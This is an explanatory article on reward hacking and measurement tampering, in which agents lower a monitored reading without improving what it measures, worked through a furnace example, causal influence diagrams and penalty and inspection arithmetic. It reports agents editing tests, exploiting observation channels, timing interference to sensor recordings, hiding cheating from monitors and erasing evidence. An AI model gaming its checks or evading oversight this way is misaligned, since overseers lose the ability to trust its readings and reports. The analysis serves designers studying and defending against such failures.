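# When agents gain by steering the features an overseer monitors

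## Constraints that depend on sensor readings

An overseer, which may be a person, another program or an organisation, usually limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) agent may do by setting a limit on a reading. A reading is the value of a monitored feature, such as a sensor output, a test result, a log entry or the score from a monitoring program, and the overseer uses it as evidence of whether the agent complies. The agent can meet the limit by improving the actual situation, which improves the reading. It can also steer the reading, which means acting so that the reading improves without a matching improvement in what the overseer takes it to measure.

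Steering a reading is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject. Researchers have several names for such steering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that they show a success it has not achieved. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal account of input tampering and traces the idea to the "delusion box", an older thought experiment in which an agent builds a box around itself to control everything it perceives.

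### Reward, cost and the penalty multiplier

The formal account comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for progress toward the goal, such as getting the mug into the sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug. In the standard model, the world is in some state S at each time step, the agent takes an action A, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on S and A. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts π to increase J(π), the total reward the agent can expect.

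Designers often care about something besides the task, such as pollution, and want it under a ceiling. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal for this purpose, the cost. Write C(π) for the total cost to expect under policy π, and d for the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

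Most learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no place for a side condition. The common solution folds the condition into the reward by means of a weight λ ≥ 0, the penalty multiplier, and looks for

the maximum over π of the minimum over λ of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

If a policy breaks the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. The best policy is therefore one that stays within the limit. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, it trains the agent on the ordinary reward minus λ times the cost, written as R − λC in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). Then it raises λ if the current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if not. Some designers choose λ in advance and keep it fixed, as Osei (2026) does in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement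 Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated factory in which the method works as intended. The agent manages inventory under changing demand and is rewarded with daily profit, while a constraint limits its carbon dioxide emissions. Without the constraint, it earned 257.8 and emitted 99.08, about three times the limit of 31.35. With the penalty in place, λ settled at 1.40, profit fell to 178.4 and emissions fell to 28.44, which is within the limit. The agent gave up roughly 31 per cent of its profit to cut emissions by 71 per cent. It could not reduce the penalty without reducing emissions, because the simulation calculates the penalty from the emissions themselves and not from a sensor reading.

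### The intended constraint and the measured constraint

In real plants, an instrument sits between the constrained quantity and the penalty. For example, a controller might run a furnace and be rewarded for the heat it delivers. Its overseer wants to keep the smoke leaving the furnace under a limit, so the training program computes a penalty from the reading of a smoke sensor in the flue. The controller sets the fuel rate and runs a small fan that engineers installed beside the sensor to blow soot off the lens. It can lower the reading by burning less fuel, which reduces both the heat and the smoke. It can also lower the reading by leaving the fuel rate alone and keeping the fan on, which blows clean air across the sensor while the same amount of smoke goes up the chimney.

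The overseer has in mind a limit on the state of the world: the expected total of c(S), where c turns an amount of smoke into a cost, should stay below d. This is the intended constraint. The training program can enforce only a limit on readings, the measured constraint, in which c(O) replaces c(S). Everitt and colleagues write the link between the two as

O = O(S; Θ),

where O is the reading and Θ describes how the sensor relates to the world. For the furnace, Θ covers whatever affects the share of the smoke that reaches the lens: soot, alignment, the air from the fan. Everitt and colleagues introduced this notation to study rewards, and it carries over to limits without change, since a penalty is part of the reward. Writing r for the furnace's reward for heat, the controller learns from

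r − λ · c(O(S; Θ)).

This matches the overseer's intended objective, r − λ · c(S), as long as Θ keeps the value the designers assumed and the sensor covers all the smoke. The algorithm has no term that keeps Θ at that value.

Mathematical guarantees for constrained learning may cover only the measured cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average of the measured cost meets the limit if the penalty multiplier grows slowly enough. It also gives a one-step counterexample for agents that learn from a trained model of costs. If the model fails to detect an unsafe action, the multiplier can grow without end while the policy stays unsafe, because no change to the policy would lower the predicted cost.

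An adjustable multiplier adds another problem, because the adjustment rule lowers λ whenever the sensor reading is below the limit. If the controller has used the fan to bring the reading well below the limit, λ falls even though the chimney emits as much smoke as before. The penalty for any smoke the sensor still detects then falls too.

Researchers in safe learning know they are assuming that the two constraints match. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which deals with unreliable rewards, states that it assumes any safety constraints are well specified. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, drop this assumption for language models. In their setting, a system draws N candidate answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest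 reward score. They define safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the learned safety model but violates the true safety criterion.

Their arithmetic shows that this takes very little error. Suppose one draw in a hundred produces an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outscores every safe answer. The chance that the system returns an unsafe answer is then at least 63 per cent with 100 draws and 99 per cent with 500. This happens without any candidate tampering with the filter, because the system chooses the highest-scoring answer that passes. Even a filter that is very accurate on average can make such errors.

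### When influence on a sensor is legitimate

Hardly any useful agent could follow a rule never to affect its own sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot whose reward depends on its own camera changes the relation between world and image every time it turns its head. They therefore allow this relation to vary within an intended range. An agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relation between the reading and the relevant features of the world outside that range.

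The furnace fan shows why the allowance matters. A two-second burst that clears soot from the lens changes Θ, and the overseer should welcome it because the reading then tracks the smoke better. An hour of continuous air changes Θ by the same physical means but makes the reading worthless. No physical threshold separates the two uses, so the overseer has to decide which values of Θ are acceptable. Without that decision, there is no fact about whether a given use of the fan counts as steering. A rule against touching the sensor would forbid the cleaning too.

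### Two forms of steering, and two failures of other kinds

The controller has options besides the fan. The table compares four options and shows whether each would still benefit the controller if the overseer's sensor always gave the true value of the quantity being limited.

| What the controller does | What happens to the reading | Would it still pay with a perfect sensor? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
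| Runs the fan across the sensor without pause | It falls, though the smoke in the flue is the same | No | Steering: altering how the sensor relates to the world |
| Sends part of the smoke up a second chimney with no sensor | It falls, and is correct for the smoke that passes the sensor | No | Steering: moving the harm out of the sensor's range |
| Draws extra air through the whole flue, where the limit applies to smoke per cubic metre | It falls, and is correct: the smoke is thinner, but as much of it leaves | Yes | Exploiting a badly chosen criterion |
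| Raises the limit stored in the control software | It stays the same, and no longer counts as a violation | Yes | Rewriting the criterion |

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that altered the sensor's relation to the world in the computer game NetHack. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in a dungeon. The agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This causes hallucinations, during which every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the reward program, which relied on the symbol on the screen, recorded a success. At first the researchers had seen only the success rate, an unprecedented 40 per cent.

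An agent can move harm to where a sensor won't detect it, without tampering with the sensor. Dharna and colleagues mention a cleaning robot whose reward depends on *visible* clutter, which could lead it to hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Osei's simulated robot has a simpler version of the same choice, since it can cover dirt with a rug or carry it to a bin. Sealing and calibrating every sensor does not prevent this kind of hiding.

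The two forms overlap. If an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so in one sense its relation to the world is intact. Everitt and colleagues nonetheless count this as tampering, because they define the relation by the features that matter to the task, and the image no longer tracks those. By the same reasoning, one could describe the second chimney as changing how the reading relates to total smoke. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a tamper-proof sensor would stop the fan but not the second chimney.

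A badly chosen criterion is a different problem, and better instruments do not solve it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The points were genuine under the game's rules, so the fault lay in choosing points as the thing to maximise.

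Rewriting the criterion bypasses the reading altogether. Everitt and colleagues treat it separately, as tampering with the reward function, and propose different remedies for it. Some coding agents already do this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to catch such behaviour, checks for agents that edit the test files or hard-code the test cases, which means writing a program that returns the expected answers to the known tests without solving the problem. Editing the files rewrites the criterion, while hard-coding is closer to the second chimney, because the tests run correctly but don't cover the inputs on which the program fails.

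### Why no intention to deceive is needed

The furnace controller can learn to "tamper" with a reading or "hide" smoke without intending to deceive anyone. Early in training it tries actions more or less at random, and sometimes it runs the fan for longer than usual. The reading drops, the penalty shrinks, and the total reward for that stretch rises. The training algorithm then makes the actions that preceded the higher reward more likely. After enough repetitions, the controller runs the fan whenever it burns a lot of fuel. It never represents the overseer, the purpose of the limit, or the difference between smoke and a smoke reading. It receives only a number that doesn't record how the reading came down.

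Dharna and colleagues likewise observe that other NetHack agents, which piled up points on the early levels and neglected the game's real goal, did not know that anyone disapproved. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether serious tampering would require advanced causal reasoning, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

Some evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which tested language models in small grid-based games. The models were given the grid, their own identity in it and the list of possible actions, but not the objective or the reward rules. In one game, Tomato Watering, stepping on a bucket tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward, which is computed from appearances, and 3.41 on the hidden score for tomatoes actually watered.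 Çağatan and Zhao call such gaps "consistent with exploiting the observation channel". They are right to be cautious, because a model could produce these averages either by seeking out the bucket or by wandering onto it. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both measures. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward in other games from the same collection, the gap between observed and hidden scores widened.

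Some exploits are intentional, however. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that earlier, simple algorithms found exploits more or less by accident, and training reinforced those exploits because they scored well. More recent models sometimes reason in writing about how to fool the grader. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such reasoning lets a model find an exploit far sooner than random trial would. But whether an exploit is possible depends on what the agent's actions can affect in the steps leading to the penalty.

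## How to trace the causal paths from an agent's actions to its penalty

A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows what an agent's decisions can affect and how those effects reach the reward and the penalty. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are utilities (the quantities that training maximizes), and round nodes are all other variables. A penalty is a utility that counts negatively. A solid arrow means one variable directly influences another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

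Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when training pushes it toward an objective. The method can be applied without knowing how the system works inside, assuming only that the system is capable enough to find the actions that raise its utility.

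### Drawing the furnace

An analyst can draw and read a diagram in six steps:

1. List the agent's decisions.
2. List the variables those decisions can affect, including the condition of the instruments.
3. Add the readings, and the reward and penalty.
4. Draw an arrow from each variable to everything it directly influences.
5. Follow the arrows forward from each decision and mark every path that ends at the penalty.
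6. Among the marked paths, pick out those that pass through the sensor reading without passing through the state the overseer wants to limit.

The furnace controller makes one decision, D, which sets the fuel rate and the fan. D affects the heat H, the smoke S and the airflow at the lens, which is part of the sensor's relation to the world, Θ. The reading O depends on S and Θ. The training program calculates the penalty P from O and the reward R from H. Fuel quality, which the controller can't influence, also affects the smoke. If the controller can see the previous reading, a dotted arrow runs from that reading to D.

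| Path | What happens along it | Does it pass through the smoke? |
|---|---|---|
| D → H → R | More fuel gives more heat, which earns reward | No, but it does not lead to the penalty either |
| D → S → O → P | Less fuel gives less smoke, a lower reading and a smaller penalty | Yes |
| D → Θ → O → P | The fan blows clean air across the lens, which gives a lower reading and a smaller penalty | No |

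The overseer wants the controller to reduce its penalty along the smoke path. The airflow path is the one that step 6 picks out.

No arrow runs directly from the smoke to the penalty, although the overseer would like one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) explains why, using the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers both receive measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, but nobody measures sunshine itself, so the developers cannot score an answer about it against the truth. In general, a training objective cannot depend directly on a variable that the developers do not observe.

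This diagram omits the second chimney because a single node stands for all the smoke. To include it, the analyst must separate the total smoke, T, from the smoke in the main flue, M, and add a node V for the share of the smoke that goes up the main flue. T and V both influence M, and M influences the reading. The path D → V → M → O → P reaches the penalty without passing through T. Since the overseer wants to limit T, the analyst also picks out this path in step 6. The quantity the overseer intends to limit therefore needs its own node, even when the sensor appears to measure it.

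### What counts as an incentive

A path through a variable shows that the agent might be able to use that variable. *Agent Incentives* defines a stricter property, the instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent's influence on a variable affects the agent's utility.

Let U be the agent's total utility and i the information it has when it decides. For a variable X and an alternative decision d, write X_d for the value X would take if the agent chose d. Write U(X_d) for the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in situation i if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

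E[U(X_d) | i] ≠ E[U | i].

The definition isolates the contribution of one variable, X, by changing the decision's effect on X and leaving its other effects alone. In the furnace example, suppose the penalty equals the reading, and the fan cuts the reading to a quarter of the true smoke.

| Fuel | Fan | Reward for heat | Smoke | Reading | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Off | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
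| High | On | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Low | Off | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Low | On | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The best setting is high fuel with the fan on, which earns 8. We can test for an incentive on the airflow by replacing it with its fan-off value while keeping the heat and smoke as they are. Utility falls from 8 to 2, so the incentive exists. We can test for an incentive on the smoke by replacing it with what low fuel would produce while keeping the heat at 10 and the fan running. The reading becomes 0.5 and utility rises to 9.5, so this incentive exists too. No real setting earns 9.5, because the controller cannot get the heat of high fuel with the smoke of low fuel.

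The controller thus has an incentive on the smoke, yet its best policy leaves the smoke at its maximum. An incentive on a variable means that influencing it matters to the agent's utility, but the agent may not move it in the direction the overseer wants, or at all.

### Ruling an incentive out

Using the definition to identify an incentive requires numbers that an analyst often lacks. *Agent Incentives* proves a criterion that uses only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces the incentive.

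One half of the proof shows that there can be no incentive without such a path. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. In either case, the two expectations in the definition are equal.

Proving the other half requires an example in which the incentive exists. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple one in which every variable is either 0 or 1. Each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X instead took the value that results from choosing 0, the utility would drop to 0, so the agent has an incentive on X.

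But these numbers were chosen to make the incentive appear, and the real system's numbers may be different. Suppose the training program penalizes the furnace only when the reading exceeds 10. None of the four settings produces a reading that high, so the controller gains nothing by using the fan. The diagram still has all its arrows, but the controller no longer has an incentive to change the airflow. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, conclude more generally that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present.

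The proof also suggests where a designer can intervene, since cutting either half of the path is enough. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. If investors trust the system, its forecast of a bankruptcy could cause the bankruptcy, so it may gain by making self-fulfilling forecasts. One proposed design flips a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a program later scores it against the actual outcome. The system's answers can therefore influence the world only when its reward is fixed.

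A path through the sensor does not show that the agent's influence is improper, either. The two-second burst that cleans the lens and the hour of continuous air follow the same arrows, from the decision through Θ to the reading. Clark (2026) makes a similar point in *The Veto Variable* about agents that humans can override. A well-behaved agent also makes overrides less likely by earning trust, so an incentive to make them less likely is not in itself a sign of danger.

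### Events the agent cannot bring about

The path in the criterion must start at the agent's decision, which an earlier definition did not require. In the 2019 paper, an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could get more utility by setting that variable however it liked. The graphical test requires only a path from the variable to a utility node, after the analyst removes dotted arrows that carry no useful information.

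Carey and colleagues replaced this definition because it includes events the agent cannot cause. By the 2019 definition, a chess program has such an incentive on whether its opponent gives up at once, although it cannot force the opponent to do so. The furnace controller would have an intervention incentive on fuel quality, since cleaner fuel would lower its penalty. The newer definition excludes both, so it better predicts what the agent will do.

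*Agent Incentives* keeps the older concept under the name "value of control". It has a practical use because, according to the 2019 paper, a diagram only approximates reality, so an agent may find an influence that the designers did not draw. For example, players of a Super Mario game have shown that certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code, which in principle would let an agent rewrite its score.

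Suppose an engineer adds a node to the furnace diagram for the smoke limit stored in the control software. Raising this limit would lower the controller's penalty. If no arrow runs from the controller's decision to the stored limit, the controller has no instrumental control incentive on it. That conclusion depends on the missing arrow, so the engineer should confirm that the controller cannot write to the file that holds the limit. Other variables that have value of control but no instrumental control incentive are also worth checking for access the designers overlooked.

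The newer definition also excludes side effects. An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable that does not influence its utility, even if every optimal policy changes that variable. The furnace may cover a neighbor's washing with soot every day without any incentive to do so. Showing that an agent has no incentive to control a variable therefore does not show that the agent will leave it unchanged.

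### Clicks and opinions

*Agent Incentives* applies the criterion to a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to show posts that match the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make the clicks easier to predict.

In the diagram, the posts influence clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The posts also influence the user's opinions, and these influenced opinions affect the clicks. This second path satisfies the criterion, so the diagram admits an incentive to change opinions. If more emotional users are easier to predict, for example, the system could raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions. The user's original opinions have value of control because they affect the clicks, but they have no control incentive because the system cannot change them.

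The designers cannot easily stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change what the system is rewarded for. In the redesigned version, a separately trained model predicts how many clicks each post would get if the user still held their original opinions, and the reward depends on that prediction. Changing the user's opinions therefore no longer affects the reward. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has an incentive to choose posts that interest the user.

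Whether this works depends on how the designers train the prediction model. If they train it on users who have already read a long series of posts, its predictions will include the effects of changed opinions. Posts that tend to change opinions may then score well, and the system will favor them even though the diagram has no path through the user's opinions. Carey and colleagues describe this as one variable acting as a proxy for another. They suggest training the model on data in which each user sees only one post, or using a model that assumes posts do not affect one another.

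A similar redesign of the furnace would base the penalty on the smoke predicted from the fuel rate, which the fan cannot change.

### Sensors that the agent can alter

Everitt and colleagues use the same method to study agents that act over several time steps and cannot observe the whole state of the world. At each step t there is a hidden state S_t, a sensor relation Θ_t, an observation O_t and a reward R_t. The designer wants the first action, A_1, to affect the next reward through the state:

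A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2.

If the agent can also influence how the sensor relates to the world, the diagram has a second path:

A_1 → Θ_2 → O_2 → R_2.

They conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the observations that determine its reward, though the diagram can't establish that it does.

They describe a small grid world in which an agent can gain reward through this path. The agent is supposed to push a diamond into a goal area, and it sees only four squares, above and to the right of its position. The reward program counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. When the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four visible squares and stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without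 having to move the real diamond.

The criterion covers only diagrams with a single decision, but an agent like this makes many. An analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, or hold the agent's later behavior fixed and examine one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) uses the second approach to show that training on approval of each step removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards.

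### Shared and separate sensors

In the grid world, the agent and the reward program use the same camera. The agent needs the picture to find its way around, so it has a reason to leave the camera alone. In a diagram, a shared reading has two outgoing arrows, one to the penalty and one to the agent's next decision.

Each arrow gives the agent a different reason to influence the reading. Suppose the controller used the furnace's smoke reading to adjust the combustion, but the penalty didn't depend on it. Every path from the reading to the controller's utility would then pass through the controller's own later decisions. Everitt and colleagues note that in such cases the only reason to influence a variable is to make it more informative. The controller would run the fan just long enough to clean the lens. Once the penalty depends on the reading too, the controller also has a reason to push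 the reading down. Running the fan continuously lowers the penalty, but the controller loses the information it needs to burn fuel efficiently.

If the controller has its own smoke sensor elsewhere in the flue, it can blow air across the overseer's sensor without losing any information of its own. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the net incentive to tamper. Many real installations use separate sensors, often for good reasons. An overseer may install a dedicated compliance sensor to keep it independent of the controller, but this also removes the controller's reason to keep that sensor accurate.

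Sharing a sensor gives only partial protection. The agent in the grid world still does best by covering its own view with fake diamonds, because it barely needs the camera once it knows where the goal is. An agent can also time its interference. If the training program records the smoke once a minute and the controller reads the sensor between recordings, the controller can run the fan only while the program is recording.

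When an agent and its overseer observe different things, the agent can have reason to interfere with the overseer's observations even if both want the same outcome. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that shares a human's reward function without knowing what it is, where each sees a different part of the world. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. The paper proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere, because doing so can tell the human something only the assistant knows. In the paper's experimental model, the assistant had more incentive to interfere when it had more private information.

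Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the assistant's effect on what the human observes, and still form well-calibrated beliefs about the world, though with more uncertainty. A penalty program usually makes no such allowance. It is like their example of a person who sees 37 degrees on a thermometer and acts as if that were the temperature, regardless of what the assistant may have done to the thermometer.

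### What the diagram leaves out

The analyst's conclusions depend on drawing the right arrows. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the analyst must know the causal relationships in advance, but adds that many of them follow from the design of the agent and its objective. An engineer can find the arrow from the reading to the penalty in the training code, but the arrows between the agent's actions and the reading follow less from the design, because they depend on the physical plant or the software around the agent. To foresee the NetHack exploit, the researchers would have needed an arrow from what the character eats to what the screen displays. Causal relationships can also change over time, which these diagrams represent poorly. If workers add a second chimney after the analyst has drawn the diagram, the diagram will be missing a path.

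Even if the arrows are right, the criterion describes what an optimal policy would use, and training may produce a different policy. An agent may never try the action that starts a path. In the tomato-watering game, for example, every model could step on the bucket tile, but not every model gained from it.

Training can also produce an agent that pursues a low reading even if the readings were accurate throughout training. Suppose engineers train the furnace controller with the fan disconnected. Keeping the smoke low and keeping the reading low then require the same actions, so the training data doesn't favor either goal. When the engineers connect the fan, the two goals require different actions. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere. If a training method may produce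 any agent that is capable in the training situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside them.

They apply the result to a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. The outcome is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, because every system that performs optimally under all conditions will then reproduce the engineer's judgments, errors included. In the furnace example, a fan that works during training corresponds to the engineer's learnable mistakes, because the controller earns more by matching the faulty reading than by limiting the smoke.

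The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is. *Agent Incentives* says that its results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. In the furnace diagram, the smoke path and the airflow path look equally attractive. With the invented numbers, starting from high fuel with the fan off, switching to low fuel or turning on the fan lowers the penalty by 6. But the controller loses 4 in heat by switching to low fuel and nothing by turning on the fan.

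## How to work out when changing the reading pays

An agent gains by steering a reading when steering leaves it with more reward than it could earn by complying. Once an analyst has found a causal path that reaches the reading without passing through the world, they still have to work out how much reward each of the agent's options would leave it with.

### The gain under a hard limit

The comparison is simplest when the limit is hard, meaning that training rejects any policy whose readings exceed it, however much reward the policy earns. The agent's best return is then the highest among policies whose readings stay within the limit. The overseer had in mind the highest return among policies that keep the world within it. The agent gains the difference:

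G = max{J(π) : C_O(π) ≤ d} − max{J(π) : C_S(π) ≤ d}.

Here C_O(π) is the expected cost calculated from the readings, and C_S(π) is the expected cost calculated from the true state.

Suppose the furnace controller has three settings. A full burn with the fan off earns 10 but breaks the smoke limit. A cleaner burn earns 6 and stays within it. A full burn with the fan blowing air across the sensor earns 9, because the engineers now subtract 1 for the fan's electricity. The last two settings pass the sensor check, so the controller can earn 9. Only the cleaner burn complies with the smoke limit, so G is 9 − 6 = 3.

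G can be positive without any steering. If the sensor were broken and always read low, a full burn with the fan off would pass too, and G would be 10 − 6 = 4. The controller would be breaking the limit undetected without having changed the reading. An analyst therefore needs to know which policy achieves the first maximum as well as how large G is.

An agent gains by steering only if it can change the reading without changing what the reading measures, and only if the limit binds, meaning complying lowers the agent's reward. If the cleaner burn also earned 10, the controller would gain nothing by running the fan. In the simulated factory with the carbon dioxide limit, complying reduced the agent's profit by 79.4. In a real plant with the same figures, fooling the emissions sensor would be profitable if it cost less than that.

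Steering must also lower the agent's reward by less than complying does. Running the fan lowers the controller's reward by 1, and the cleaner burn lowers it by 4. The fan's electricity counts only because the engineers included it in the reward. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that an AI agent may use the provider's resources to conceal its conduct without bearing their cost.

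Finally, the benefit has to arrive within the period whose reward the training counts. Suppose the fan does not reach the lens until the controller spends a day moving a duct into position, which lowers its reward by 5. From the next day on, steering earns 3 a day more than complying. If training maximizes each day's reward separately, the controller never moves the duct. If training counts three days together, the controller gives up 5 to gain 6. If training has no fixed end and weights each day γ times as heavily as the day before, moving the duct increases the weighted total when 3γ/(1 − γ) > 5, or γ > 0.625. Likewise, a fine that arrives after the counted period does not affect what the agent learns.

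### Raising the penalty on the reading

Most training programs use a penalty in place of a hard limit. Let the program subtract λ whenever the smoke reading exceeds the limit.

| Setting | Does the sensor record a violation? | Is the smoke over the limit? | Return | Return at λ = 0.5 | Return at λ = 2 | Return at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full burn, fan off | Yes | Yes | 10 − λ | 9.5 | 8 | −90 |
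| Full burn, air across the sensor | No | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cleaner burn | No | No | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The controller does best to break the limit openly when λ is below 1, and to run the fan when λ is above 1. The cleaner burn is not the best choice at any λ, because the penalty applies only to recorded violations, and the full burn with air has none. If an overseer raised λ from 0.5 to 2, the recorded violations would stop but the chimney would smoke as much as before.

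If the training program adjusts λ automatically, λ rises until the controller turns on the fan, then drifts back down until the controller again does better by breaking the limit openly. λ hovers around 1, and the controller alternates between the two ways of breaking the limit.

With the fan disconnected, any λ above 4 would have produced the cleaner burn. A penalty on the reading works when the agent loses less by complying than by avoiding the penalty some other way. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar result with a simple model of reinforcement learning in which a monitor catches some cheating and training penalizes what it catches. The penalty can restore honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment loses the system less than the penalty would and concealed cheating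 earns more than honest work. The furnace meets both conditions once λ exceeds 1, since running the fan reduces the controller's earnings by only 1, to 9, and the cleaner burn earns 6. If better fuel let the cleaner burn earn 9.5, the second condition would fail, and a λ of just over 0.5 would be enough to make the controller comply.

Experiments with language models in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) support the same conclusion. Models that lost reward whenever a monitor flagged them still consistently learned to reward hack.

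### Inspecting the furnace itself

The overseer can add evidence that doesn't come from the sensor. Suppose that on a fraction q of days an inspector opens the chimney and judges the day's smoke from the soot on its walls. If there was too much, the controller pays a fine F. Running the fan now returns 9 − qF on average, against 6 for the cleaner burn, so complying is better only if

qF > 3.

Open violation returns 10 − λ − qF, because the inspector would find that soot too. If λ is at least 1 and qF exceeds 3, open violation is also worse than complying. The overseer needs both the sensor penalty and the fine, unless the expected fine alone exceeds 4.

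The condition depends only on the product of q and F. An overseer who inspects one day in ten needs a fine above 30, and one who inspects one day in a hundred needs a fine above 300. This trade-off goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Inspections cost money and fines cost little to impose, so the cheapest policy in theory is to inspect rarely and punish heavily. Gans and Holden note that a human offender's limited wealth restricts how large the fine can be. But a company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective, so it can set the fine as high as it likes.

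Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to a pair of language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. They define the solver's deterrence margin as

p(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

Here p is the chance of an audit, r_A is the solver's reward when an audit finds its answer sound, r_M is its lower reward when an audit finds the answer unsound, and Ω is what it gains from misbehaving. The solver does better by behaving when the margin is positive. For the furnace, r_A − r_M is the fine and Ω is 3, so the condition is again qF > 3.

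Their auditor responds to incentives as well. It earns r_catch for each violation it finds, pays r_audit for each audit and loses r_fp for each false alarm. If heavy penalties have made almost every answer sound, the auditor mostly pays for audits that find nothing, so it audits less. The two sides balance when

p = Ω/(r_A − r_M) and the share of sound answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

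The solver's penalty appears in the first formula but not in the second. In the furnace example, if the inspector also chose how often to visit, raising the fine from 30 to 300 would cut the balancing inspection rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the controller would comply as often as before. Agarwal and colleagues add that training may not settle at this balance, so they have a third program keep changing the rewards as the two models learn. On programming benchmarks, this reduced made-up solutions by up to 52 per cent.

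An overseer can also avoid the problem by committing to a fixed inspection rate, however few violations turn up. Gans and Holden assume such a commitment and study a different weakness, the evidence the inspector relies on.

### When the agent can hide or erase the evidence

Suppose the controller can run short, very hot cycles that burn soot off the chimney walls. A few cycles remove some of the soot, and many remove all of it. The figures below are invented, like the others for the furnace.

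| What the steering controller does about the soot | Extra cost to the controller | Share of inspections that still find the violation | Return | Expected fine qF needed to make complying better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
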